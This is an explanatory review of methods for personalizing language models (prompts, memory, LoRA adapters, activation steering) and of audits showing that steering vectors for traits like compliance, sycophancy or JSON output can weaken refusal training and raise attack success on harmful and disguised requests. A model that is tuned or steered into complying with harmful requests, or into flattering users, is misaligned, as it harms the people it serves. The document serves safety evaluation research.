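# Personalizing language models by activation steering, prompts, adapters or memory: what happens to their safeguards

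## Four ways to tailor a model, and what counts as keeping its safeguards

Personalizing a large language model means adjusting a general-purpose model so that its replies suit one user. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a provider usually runs the same model for everybody. What the model writes depends on its input text, its weights and its activations. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and the activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from the text and the weights to produce each new token. A provider can personalize the model by changing any of the three.

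A model's safeguards are trained behaviours that should hold for every user, such as refusing harmful requests or correcting false claims. They arise from the same weights and activations that produce its tone and style, so a change meant to make the model friendlier can also alter how it responds to a dangerous request or a mistaken user.

In *Beyond Retrieval*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort most existing methods into two families, those that work on the input and those that work on the model's parameters (its weights). The input family includes written instructions and stored memories, which differ enough in practice to treat separately. Activation steering is a fourth route, which changes the model's internal activations rather than its input or weights.

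### One user, four routes

Suppose a user wants short, warm answers and has little money to spend. The simplest way to accommodate her is a *system prompt*, the instructions placed before a conversation, which here include any custom instructions she writes. She might ask for brief, friendly replies that put cheap options first. The model processes this text again for every reply, and its weights don't change. She can read, reword or delete her instructions, and a deletion takes full effect in the next conversation. But prompts control the model's behaviour only loosely. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to adapt models, cites evidence that small differences in phrasing, order and formatting change the results, and that an edit meant to improve one behaviour can disturb others.

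With *memory*, she need not write any instructions. Software saves facts or summaries from her earlier conversations (she rents a small flat, she asked twice for cheaper train tickets) and later adds some of them to the model's context. It may retrieve records that seem relevant to the current question or insert a standing profile. Which works better can depend on the task. Among the text-based methods that Cao and colleagues tested on a benchmark of personalized tasks, four retrieved records worked best for sorting news articles, while a written profile with no retrieved records worked best for predicting product ratings. Memories last from one conversation to the next until somebody removes them. They are ordinary text, so she can read them if the product shows them, but she may not know which ones the software inserted before a given reply. Deleting a record may leave behind a summary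 that drew on it.

An *adapter* is a small set of trained weights that engineers add to a frozen model. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives its rule as

W′ = W + γBA.

Here W is one of the model's original weight matrices, γ is a constant, and B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts while W stays fixed. If W is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d. Their product BA is the same size as W, but its rank is at most r, so it can shift the matrix's output in at most r independent directions. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, that is at most 8 directions out of 4,096.

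Engineers build an adapter for one user by training it on her history. *PLUME* (2026), a proposal for more efficient per-user adaptation, describes the common scheme, One PEFT Per User (PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning). Engineers first train one adapter for the task on everybody's data, then another on each user's own records, and the model runs with both added to the original weights. Histories vary widely in size and quality, and *PLUME* warns that a separate adapter for each user often overfits. If our user's records mostly concern train tickets, her adapter might learn an interest in trains along with her preference for saving money.

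Nobody can identify that preference by inspecting the adapter's numbers. The provider can undo the whole change by no longer loading the adapter, since the original weights are intact, but removing one preference and keeping the rest generally requires retraining. Different users' adapters also share some of their structure. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found that 32 directions common to one group of users' adapters captured 54% to 68% of the weight changes in other users' adapters, measured by their squared size. These directions made up 0.8% of the available dimensions, and random directions captured only 0.78% of the changes. A safety problem in one user's adapter could therefore recur in many others, although the experiment measured only structure and accuracy.

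*Activation steering* changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. It usually alters the *residual stream*, the running internal state of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Anthropic, 2021) describes how a transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by an MLP layer, which processes each token's state separately. Both layers read from the residual stream and add their output to it.

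Steering makes one more addition at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv.

Activation steering replaces h, the residual stream at one token, with h′ = h + αv, and all later layers compute from h′. The *steering vector* v is a list of numbers of the same length as h, and the *steering strength* α sets how much of it is added. Engineers usually obtain v by subtracting one set of average activations from another. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, subtracted the average for text without a trait from the average for text with it, then added the scaled result at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. For the user here, an engineer could subtract the average for curt replies from the average for warm ones, and do the same with extravagant and thrifty advice. Other systems derive the vector from the user's own history, and some combine steering with another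 method. *FleetPilot* (2026), for example, selects steering directions for each query and also keeps retrieved text in the prompt.

Setting α to zero restores the original model at once, and the provider can change α between replies. The effect lasts only while software keeps adding the vector, though the provider can store the vector indefinitely. But the vector can hold only limited information about a user. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, stored user statements as activation changes in two small Qwen models and replayed them in later conversations. When the statement was a fact, such as the name of a pet, at most 15% of replies used it properly, against 96–98% when the fact was in the prompt. Broad leanings, such as keeping to a tight budget, did somewhat better. On a scale from −1 to +1, they moved replies in the right direction by 0.20 in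 one model and 0.11 in the other, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the same statements were in the prompt. So a vector might weakly convey our user's thrift, but it would be a poor place to store her monthly budget.

Jumle's experiment also shows why readability matters. Some of the vectors, meant to store a dislike of jazz, were made by subtracting the average of similar statements about rock, pop and other music, and they led the model to recommend jazz. Subtracting the opposite statement ("I'm a huge jazz fan") corrected the direction. A user can find a mistake in a text memory by reading it, but nobody could see this reversal in the vectors' raw numbers. Jumle detected it by projecting the vectors onto the model's vocabulary.

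The routes are less distinct inside the model than they look from outside, because a prompt also changes activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, computed this change by subtracting the activations without the instruction from those with it. The change was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas the common form of steering adds the same vector with the same strength at every token it modifies. This is a reason to expect different side effects from a prompt and a vector that aim at the same trait, but it does not show which has the worse ones.

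### What each route costs to store

Storage is a large part of the case for steering, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a model has a hidden size of 4,096, meaning that the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token, and has 32 layers. The adapter has rank 8 and applies to two square matrices in each layer. As *BaRA* (2026), a paper on choosing adapter ranks, notes, LoRA cuts the trainable numbers for a square matrix from d² to 2rd. That gives

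2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers per matrix,

65,536 × 2 × 32 = 4,194,304 numbers per adapter.

At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, the adapter takes up 8,388,608 bytes, or about 8.4 MB. Retraining the same 64 matrices in full would require storing 256 times as much. A steering vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes, or about 8 KB, so one adapter takes up as much space as 1,024 vectors.

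These figures match a real configuration. Sui and colleagues report 4.19 million numbers and 8.39 MB per user for private adapters on Llama-2-7B, and a projected 8.60 GB for 1,024 users, including the shared adapter. Disk space is cheap, but an adapter also has to be in the processor's memory when its user sends a message. Thinking Machines point out that one server can hold many adapters and answer several users' requests together. But Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Compress then Serve*, consider it infeasible to keep thousands of adapters in GPU memory, so systems must keep loading and unloading them.

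The ratio of about a thousand to one depends on the design. A separate vector for each of the 32 layers would take 262 KB, and PerFit, a method that trains shifts in the activations for each user, needs 1.57 MB per user by Sui and colleagues' count. Adapters can also be made smaller. Sui and colleagues' own method stores eight numbers per user, or 16 bytes, on top of about 151 MB that all users share. Size alone is therefore a weak reason to choose one route over another, and it doesn't directly affect safety.

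### A comparison by function

Ostermann and colleagues compare the methods on eight criteria and argue that steering is a form of adaptation, like prompting and fine-tuning. Their criteria include specificity (whether a method changes only what it should), composability (whether several changes work together) and reversibility. The table gives the ratings from their detailed evidence for four methods. It has no separate entry for memory, which shares most of the properties of prompting because it is text in the context.

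| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering by difference vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | mixed | good | good | good |
| Generalization | mixed | good | good | mixed |
| Specificity | mixed | poor | mixed | good |
| Compute efficiency | good | poor | good | good |
| Data efficiency | good | poor | mixed | good |
| Composability | good | poor | good | mixed |
| Usability | good | poor | poor | mixed |
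| Reversibility | good | poor | good | good |

Ostermann and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative, since they rest on a reading of earlier papers and not on new experiments. Steering's good rating for specificity needs the most caution, because it relies largely on tests of general knowledge, where steering lowered scores by 2–4%. A model could keep its general knowledge and still refuse fewer harmful requests. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three open-weight models and found that steering one behaviour often shifted many others. Steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, even when steering towards the second weakened the first. Ostermann and colleagues list the interaction between steering and safety training as an open problem.

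Removing a vector or an adapter restores the model, but it does not undo an unsafe answer the model has already given. Being able to remove it protects users only if somebody is measuring the right behaviour and notices when it changes.

### What may vary, and what should hold for everyone

Tone, length, level of detail, language and price range are matters of preference. A provider can vary them between users without misleading or harming anyone, and a model that ignored these preferences would be less useful. By contrast, refusing dangerous requests, correcting false claims, admitting uncertainty and giving an honest opinion of someone's work are valuable partly because they don't depend on who asks or what that person would like to hear.

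Preferences and safeguards can overlap in ordinary requests. Suppose our user asks whether she can save money by putting off a repair to her car's brakes. A short, warm reply that helps her find a cheap garage respects her preferences. If the reply reassures her that worn brakes are fine for another year, personalization has weakened a safeguard. A model tailored to be brief may leave out a necessary warning, and one tailored to be warm may approve of a risky choice. Context may also justify some differences in what a model will discuss, for example with a medical professional, so the line between preference and safeguard is partly a policy choice. An evaluator has to draw that line before testing, because otherwise any loss of caution can be counted as serving the user's preferences.

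### Measuring the safeguards

Developers teach models to refuse after the main phase of training. They may train the model to imitate example refusals of harmful requests. They may also use human preferences, in a method Ostermann and colleagues summarize. People compare replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards replies that score highly. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, not a fixed rule. It depends partly on a *refusal direction*, a direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests, which is one reason to suspect that an added vector could disturb it.

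The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, whether or not the requests are disguised. If a model gives unsafe answers to 8 of 200 harmful requests, the rate is 4%. It helps to report plain and disguised requests separately, since a model can refuse a plain request but comply when the same request is disguised. The *false refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Good test sets for it include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The two rates should be read together, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but a false refusal rate of 100%.

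Honesty is harder to measure because a false answer may reflect ignorance. TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, tests whether a model's answers repeat common false beliefs. Other tests check whether a model answers "I don't know" when it lacks the information, or whether pressure leads it to contradict the answer it gives when asked neutrally. The last kind comes closest to testing honesty in the everyday sense because it compares the model's statement with its own neutral answer.

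*Sycophancy* is agreeing with, flattering or mirroring a user when the case calls for correction or independence. Tests usually ask the same question with and without a wrong answer proposed by the user, and measure the drop in accuracy. Evaluators may also challenge a correct answer and count how often the model abandons it, or ask for an opinion on an essay and vary whether the user claims to have written it. Some tests present a personal quarrel in which the user was at fault. A low rate of agreement is not enough to pass, because a model should change its mind when the user is right. For personalization, comparing the two versions of a question can also distinguish a friendly manner from a changed verdict.

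### When a method preserves a safeguard

A personalization method *preserves* a safeguard if the relevant rates are the same as for the model without personalization. These are the rates of attack success, false refusal, errors on honesty tests, and agreement on sycophancy tests. The methods must be compared at *matched strength*, which means that the evaluator has set each one to produce the intended trait equally strongly.

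Methods should be compared at the same strength of personalization, because weak personalization tends to look safe. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the original model has an attack success rate of 4%. A system prompt raises its warmth to 80 on a 100-point scale and its attack success rate to 6%. A steering vector at α = 1 raises warmth only to 40 and leaves attack success at 4%, so it looks safer than the prompt, but mostly because the model is less warm. If the vector needs α = 2 to reach a warmth of 80, and attack success is then 9%, it is less safe than the prompt at the same warmth.

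Published results show such gaps in strength. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9 on expressing personality traits, but steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1 on imitating public figures. The prompting baseline used GPT-4 and the steering used Llama 3.1 8B, so the models differed as well as the methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which evaluates steering alongside prompts and fine-tuning, found that stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. A safety result at a single value of α is therefore of little use for comparing routes without a measure of how strongly the trait was expressed.

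A prompt has no strength coefficient like α, so to match a vector to a prompt, the evaluator can measure how strongly the prompt produces the trait and then adjust α until the vector produces it equally strongly. For an adapter, the evaluator can adjust the scaling constant or the amount of training. Where one method cannot produce a trait as strongly as another, as with the public figures, it is better to report safety rates over the range that both can reach. Our user's three wishes also need separate measurements, since a vector could match the prompt on brevity and fall short on thrift.

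The check must also cover coherence. At twice the strength that worked best for leanings, Jumle's original judge, a language model, labelled 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's incoherent. Other judges were more lenient. An incoherent model may have a low attack success rate because garbled text is rarely a usable answer to a harmful request, but its safeguard has not meaningfully survived. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore compare methods among highly coherent replies.

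Finally, a claim that safeguards are unchanged needs enough test cases to support it. If a model gives unsafe answers to 4 of 100 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 2% to 10%, so a test of that size could easily miss a doubling. Evaluators should also state in advance how large an increase would count as a failure, and apply that limit to individual user profiles as well as to the average, because a method can keep safeguards intact for most users and still weaken them badly for a few.

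## Benchmarks and user trials of per-user steering

Most tests of per-user steering are writing benchmarks. The model writes a headline, review or post as a particular person would, and the evaluator scores how closely it matches the one that person wrote. These tests can show whether steering captures someone's style, but they don't measure whether the model serves that person well.

The first steering vectors described as personal were made without any user's own writing, and were personal only in that each user could choose their strength and direction. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), which trains a vector instead of computing it by subtraction. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. Training adjusts the vector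 so that adding it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, while subtracting it does the reverse. On Llama-2-7B-chat, BiPO's vectors shifted traits such as power-seeking over a wider range than those from two methods that used subtraction.

### How StyleVector works

*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces StyleVector, a method that makes a separate vector for each user from their own texts. It needs a record of past requests and what the user wrote for each one, such as an article and the headline they gave it.

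1. A general language model answers each past request without seeing the user's version. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo for these neutral texts.
2. The model that will serve the user processes each request twice, once followed by her text and once by the neutral text. Software records the activations at the last token of each, at one chosen layer.
3. The software subtracts the neutral activations from the user's and averages the differences over all her texts.
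4. When the model writes something new for her, the software adds this average, multiplied by the steering strength, at every token it generates.

With n past texts, the vector is

v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)],

where xᵢ is a past request, yᵢ is the user's text, ŷᵢ is the neutral text and h gives the activations at the last token. Both texts answer the same request, so their common subject matter should largely cancel out and leave her style.

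Take an imaginary model with only two numbers per token, the first higher for warmer text and the second higher for longer text. The user from the previous section, who likes short, warm replies, has written two emails. Her first email gives (5, 2) and its neutral version (2, 3), a difference of (3, −1). Her second gives (4, 1) and its neutral version (3, 4), a difference of (1, −3). The average is v = (2, −2). If the model's state while writing a new email is (1, 5) and α is 0.5, steering changes it to

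(1, 5) + 0.5 × (2, −2) = (2, 4),

which is warmer and shorter. Setting α to −0.5 gives (0, 6), which is colder and longer. A real model's numbers have no such labels, but the sign works the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, negative strengths moved the text away from the user's style, and very large positive ones disrupted the writing.

One user wrote parenting headlines, often with a colon followed by "Tips for" or "What Parents Need to Know". For an article on keeping teenagers safe online, the unsteered model wrote "Set boundaries and rules for internet use", while the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". When the researchers had GPT rewrite the user's old headlines without colons and recalculated the steering vector, the new headline had no colon.

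### StyleVector's scores and costs

Zhang and colleagues tested StyleVector with Llama-2-7B-chat on six tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, two benchmarks built from text that real people wrote. The tasks covered news headlines, paper titles and abstracts, tweets, product reviews and Reddit posts, and each task had about 1,500 to 4,600 users. The baselines were retrieval, which put two of the user's past texts in the prompt, and a rank-8 LoRA adapter for each user. One of the two scores was ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

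StyleVector had the highest ROUGE-L on all six tasks. Its lead over the better of retrieval and adapters trained on the users' texts was about 1% for abstracts and news headlines, 4% for reviews and Reddit posts, 10% for tweets and 24% for paper titles. Some of that lead reflects weak baselines, because retrieval and adapters each scored below the unpersonalized model on three of the six tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the vector is specific to the user. GPT-3.5 wrote the neutral texts, so the vector includes differences between human writing and GPT-3.5's as well as differences between this user and other people. Steering with another user's vector would help separate the two, but the baselines did not include that. The vectors do carry some information about individuals, since they fell into clusters with recognizable habits, such as starting headlines with a number.

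The evidence that steering saves time and storage is stronger, at least compared with adapters. For the abstract-writing task, building a vector took 27 seconds per user, while training an adapter took 132. Replies took 15.6 seconds with steering, 18.9 with retrieval and 22.6 with an adapter, which the server first had to load and merge into the model. Retrieval was faster than steering for reviews, at 8.2 seconds against 11.8, because those users had short histories to search. A vector took up about 1/1,700 of the adapter's disk space.

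### Repairs to the method

StyleVector's subtraction cancels only what the request determines. If our user mentions her dog in every email, whatever the subject, the neutral versions won't mention it, and the dog may end up in her "style". Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to filter out such material before computing the vector. For each token in one of her past texts, a small language model calculates

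Δ = log p(token | her other texts) − log p(token | no history).

The score Δ is large when knowing her other writing makes the token much easier to predict. If "bargain" has a probability of 0.02 without her history and 0.06 with it, Δ is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, which passes the threshold of 1.0 that the researchers used for reviews. A common word that goes from 0.50 to 0.55 scores about 0.1 and is removed. A language model turns the remaining tokens into a fluent description of her preferences, and the software computes the vector from that description and her original texts. The filter would remove something she mentioned once, but it would keep a dog she mentions in every email, because her other emails make the dog predictable.

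Zhao and colleagues tested SteerX on Amazon film and television reviews and on Reddit posts, using the 100 most active users and two Qwen3 models. Every personalized method kept two of the user's past texts in the prompt, so the results show what steering adds to retrieval. Style vectors added little. On METEOR, a word-overlap score that the researchers treat as their main measure, retrieval alone scored 0.2090 for reviews with the smaller model, compared with 0.2099 with an ordinary style vector added and 0.2140 with SteerX's version. For Reddit posts with the larger model, retrieval alone scored 0.2221, higher than with the ordinary vector (0.2148) or SteerX's (0.2154).

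SteerX's best results on the same two tests, 0.2238 and 0.2329, came from a different technique, which amplifies the effect of the user's history on the model's scores for the next token. This technique does not change the model's internal activations, so its results are not evidence for activation steering as defined here.

*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes GLASS, a method that deals with the mixture of style and content in another way. GLASS uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. Single features tend to have more specific meanings than the original numbers. GLASS averages the features over everything the user wrote and converts the average back into one "global" vector. It also groups the user's past requests by vocabulary and computes a "local"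 vector for each group by contrasting examples from the user's history with examples from other people's. For a new request, it applies the global vector plus the local vector of the nearest group, so it can treat a formal email and a casual post differently.

The global and local vectors both contributed. On news headlines, the full method had a ROUGE-L of 0.1640, which fell to 0.1379 without the global vector and 0.1552 without the local ones. The evidence for using sparse features comes from paper titles, where averaging them scored 0.4064 and averaging ordinary activations scored 0.3829.

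FleetPilot, by Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), computes a new direction for every query. The model processes each past request and its recorded response twice, once with related texts from the user's history in the prompt and once with texts from other users. Subtracting the two sets of activations gives a direction for that exchange. Because the response is the same both times, the direction can't reflect differences between human and machine writing. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it might still reflect the topic or length of the surrounding texts.

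FleetPilot stores two such directions per exchange, one taken after the attention layer and one from the MLP layer. When a query arrives, it finds the most similar past exchanges, averages their directions and adds each average at the point in the network it came from. It also leaves retrieved text in the prompt, so the model has to process the user's records again for every reply, which steering alone would avoid.

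### Is steering better than retrieval or adapters?

Three of the papers tested news headline generation on LaMP. The table gives their ROUGE-L scores, using the best result where a paper tried several versions of a baseline. The models and samples differ between papers, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | No personalization | Past texts in prompt | Adapter | StyleVector | Newer steering method |
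|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.0398 | 0.0403 | 0.0407 | 0.0411 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.1311 | 0.1126 | 0.1511 | 0.1524 | 0.1640 (GLASS) |
| Du and colleagues | 0.1297 | 0.1515 | 0.1613 | 0.1540 | 0.1666 (FleetPilot) |

The researchers' own method came first in every row. StyleVector narrowly beat adapters in its own paper and in the GLASS paper, which shares three of its authors. In the FleetPilot paper, by a separate group, StyleVector lost to the best adapter by about 5%. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) still credits per-user adapters with the strongest personalization, but notes that they scale poorly and do worse when a user's history is short. It instead trains a network to predict a steering vector from three examples, so the provider doesn't have to compute or store anything for each user.

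The results for retrieval conflict more sharply. Adding a user's past texts to the prompt improved headlines in the FleetPilot paper but made them worse in the GLASS paper. For paper titles, Chen and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 0.3880 without personalization and 0.1935 with retrieval. Relevant examples would not normally halve a score, so the prompt or the output format may have caused the drop. A large improvement over that baseline is therefore weak evidence that steering works well.

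In FleetPilot's test on web tasks, most of the improvement came from examples in the prompt rather than from steering. The model had to choose the right web function for a user's request and fill in the details. It was right 60.2% of the time with no examples and 84.2% with three examples in the prompt. FleetPilot, which also had examples in the prompt, reached 85.7%. Steering made the 200 sampled queries take 16% longer, compared with 6% longer for abstract writing.

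Steering should have its clearest advantage when users have short histories, since a handful of texts is little to train an adapter on. With about six past abstracts per user, the steering method FleetPilot scored 0.3920 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and the best adapter scored 0.3764. But another steering method scored slightly higher than FleetPilot on ROUGE-L, and a method that generates several replies and picks the one that best suits the user scored slightly higher on METEOR.

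Word overlap is a crude measure of style, and Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to rate how well each text matched its user, from 1 to 5. For headlines, GLASS averaged 2.09, the better adapter 1.96, StyleVector 1.95 and retrieval 1.29. The ranking favours steering, but GPT-5 rated even the best imitations poorly, with no method averaging above 2.16 on any of the four tasks.

On this evidence, steering is a real alternative to adapters for imitating a writing style, especially when histories are short or there are many users. The case for using it to replace text in the prompt is much weaker, because the strongest results either keep that text or come from comparisons in which retrieval performed suspiciously badly. Jumle's pet-name experiment also showed that a vector stores facts poorly, so success with headlines is no reason to expect one to store our user's budget.

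### Trials with people, and products

Benchmarks don't measure whether people want to control a model this way. In one small trial, 14 participants each tried three chatbots that used steering to follow preferences. The researchers chose steering because many people struggle to put their preferences into a prompt, whereas a steering strength is easy to adjust. The three interfaces, SELECT, CALIBRATE and LEARN, ranged from letting users choose the settings directly to having the chatbot work them out. Steering brought conversations closer to what participants wanted, but they disagreed on the best interface. Their choices depended on how much they valued control, ease of use and being able to see what the chatbot was doing. Fourteen people are too few to rank the designs, and a short trial can't show whether users would keep adjusting a setting after the first week.

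One design for on-device assistants learned common patterns of preference from 1,000 artificial personas, then adjusted its steering in response to simple feedback. It was also evaluated in simulation, so the results show that the mechanism can follow feedback, but not that people would give such feedback or like the result.

A web search turned up no commercial assistant that offers per-user activation steering, though a company could use it without announcing it. Some commercial assistants are personalized with plain text. Dynatrace's *Personalize Assist responses* (2026), a guide to the assistant in its monitoring software, describes two free-form fields, one for a profile of the user and one for custom instructions, which apply to every conversation. Text fields like these work with any model, but steering requires access to the activations, which a company does not have if it rents a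 model that returns only text. Companies do seem interested in steering, since the GLASS paper has authors at Xiaomi and the FleetPilot paper has authors at Xiaohongshu, both Chinese technology companies.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The main experiments on StyleVector, SteerX, GLASS and FleetPilot do not report a refusal rate, an honesty score or a test of sycophancy. Their tasks give a model little reason to refuse a request or correct anyone. The scoring could even reward false statements. If a user's real review contained a false claim about a product, a generated review that repeated the claim would score higher than one that omitted it, because it would overlap more with the real review.

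BiPO's evaluation covered truthfulness, made-up facts and refusals, but with vectors trained for each purpose. On Llama-2-7B-chat, adding a vector trained to produce compliance raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to 73%. Subtracting it lowered the rate on disguised requests from 16% to 0%. For the persona vectors, such as power-seeking, the reported check for side effects was a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy was between 45.4% and 46.0% with steering and 45.9% without. Cao and colleagues did not report whether the persona vectors changed how often the model refused.

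## Safety audits of steered models: do they still refuse?

Several research groups have steered models towards a harmless aim, such as a personality trait or an output format, and then sent them harmful requests. They compare each model's attack success rate with and without steering. Steered models usually still refuse plain harmful requests, but many comply with disguised ones more often than they do without steering. The size of the change varies greatly between steering vectors and models, and some vectors make a model refuse more.

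### Nine traits in six models

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and self-awareness. Each vector was the difference between a model's activations on multiple-choice answers that showed the trait and on answers that showed its opposite. They applied the vectors at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 in six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5).

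The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100. Li and colleagues sent each one in plain form and in two disguised forms made with fixed templates. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each reply safe, unsafe or incomprehensible. The attack success rate left out incomprehensible replies, which made up less than 5% of the total in nearly every test.

On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points in either direction. That is still a large change for a model that starts near zero, since a rise from 4% to 14% more than triples the number of unsafe answers. On disguised requests, some traits often raised the rate by more than 30 points. The largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. These extremes come from hundreds of combinations of trait, model, strength and attack, so they show the range of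 effects rather than the effect of a typical vector. They are far too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 requests.

Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised the attack success rate. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it, although that aim has no obvious connection to caution. A developer therefore can't judge a vector's safety from its label. Li and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to whether a vector points along the model's refusal direction or against it. Reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect.

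Larger models were not more stable. Within the Qwen family, the bigger models started with lower attack success rates but changed more under steering.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, followed up with Llama-3.1-8B and two of the Qwen models. They steered the models with vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown), then tested them with plain requests and six kinds of attack. At α = 1, the average attack success rate across all tests rose from 1.5% to 12.5% for Llama, from 9.0% to 26.8% for the 14B Qwen model and from 24.5% to 35.0% for the 7B one.

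Steering can weaken safeguards even on plain requests, as it did in Llama. Averaged over the three vectors, it raised Llama's attack success rate on these requests by 0.4 points at α = 0.5, 8.0 points at α = 1 and 24.4 points at α = 1.5. With the corrigibility vector alone, the rise at α = 1.5 was 43.7 points. The Qwen models' averages rose by only 2.0 and 5.2 points at that strength. A developer who tested Llama only at α = 0.5 would have had little warning of the increase at α = 1.5. Steering with negative strengths also made Llama more vulnerable to several of the attacks.

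A general loss of ability does not explain these failures. At α = 1, Llama and the Qwen models lost at most 2.2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although Llama lost up to 6.8 points on a mathematics test. Li and colleagues' own check of general knowledge is less convincing because their unsteered Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.1% on MMLU, while Li and Kasneci measured 73.0% for the same model. This gap suggests that one team ran the test incorrectly.

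### Steering for compliance, JSON and brevity

The traits in those audits are mostly ones that safety researchers study, not ones that a provider would offer to users. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) chose aims that a developer might have. One vector was meant to make the model more compliant, so that it would refuse fewer harmless requests. They built it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. The other was meant to make the model answer in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. They built it by comparing requests with and without an instruction to use JSON.

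Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 6% in Llama-2-7B, from 2% to 0% in Llama-3-8B and from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74% in Llama-2-7B, from 63% to 69% in Llama-3-8B and from 69% to 81% in Gemma 7B.

Xiong and colleagues then sent the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard set. Both vectors raised the attack success rate on plain requests in all three models. The compliance vector raised Llama-3's rate from 2% to 38.5%. Llama-3 had originally refused only two in 100 harmless requests, so the developer would get two more helpful answers per 100 harmless requests and about 36 more unsafe answers per 100 harmful requests.

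The compliance result probably overstates the danger of ordinary tuning. The compliance vector was meant to suppress refusals, and Xiong and colleagues chose its strength partly by looking for a low refusal rate on harmful questions. The JSON vector is a better test of side effects, because its purpose is unrelated to refusal and a formula set its strength. The JSON vector raised Llama-2's attack success rate on plain requests from 0% to 11.5%.

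Adaptive attacks are harder to resist than fixed disguises, because software keeps revising the request in response to the model's replies. One such attack succeeded on 77% of the HarmBench requests against the unsteered Llama-2, 95% with the compliance vector and about 89% with the JSON vector. The model's defence against this attack was already weak before steering, unlike its defence against plain requests. Two other adaptive attacks on Llama-2 also succeeded more often with steering, but Xiong and colleagues tried them on only 50 requests. A rise from 10% to 20% in that test means five more unsafe answers, which could easily be chance.

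The most relevant result for the user who wants short, warm replies comes from a conciseness vector that Li and Kasneci tested on Qwen2.5-7B. The vector shortened replies and barely changed the false refusal rate. At α = 1, attack success on plain requests rose from 2.4% to 4.6%. Under the six attacks, the change in attack success ranged from a fall of 20.9 percentage points to a rise of 26.1, and the average over all seven tests rose from 24.5% to 32.5%. An evaluator who used only the attack with the 20.9-point fall would have concluded that the vector made the model much safer.

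None of these audits tested warmth, but Li and Kasneci tested a vector for sycophancy, a different trait that likely accompanies warmth. The vector raised the average attack success rate by 10.6 points, but raised the measured sycophancy of the replies by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale. So a vector can weaken a model's refusals even when it barely changes the trait it was meant to change.

### Passing ordinary tests and failing under attack

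Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity, or changing only what one means to change, into three kinds:

- *General specificity* means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
- *Control specificity* means that it keeps behaviours closely related to the target. If the aim is to reduce false refusals, the model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
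- *Robust specificity* means that it keeps those related behaviours under changed conditions, such as an attack.

For each kind, they measure the change

Δ = m(M′) − m(M),

where M is the original model, M′ is the steered model and m is a score such as accuracy or safety. A large negative Δ is a loss. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, most had checked general specificity in some form, two had checked control specificity and none had checked robust specificity.

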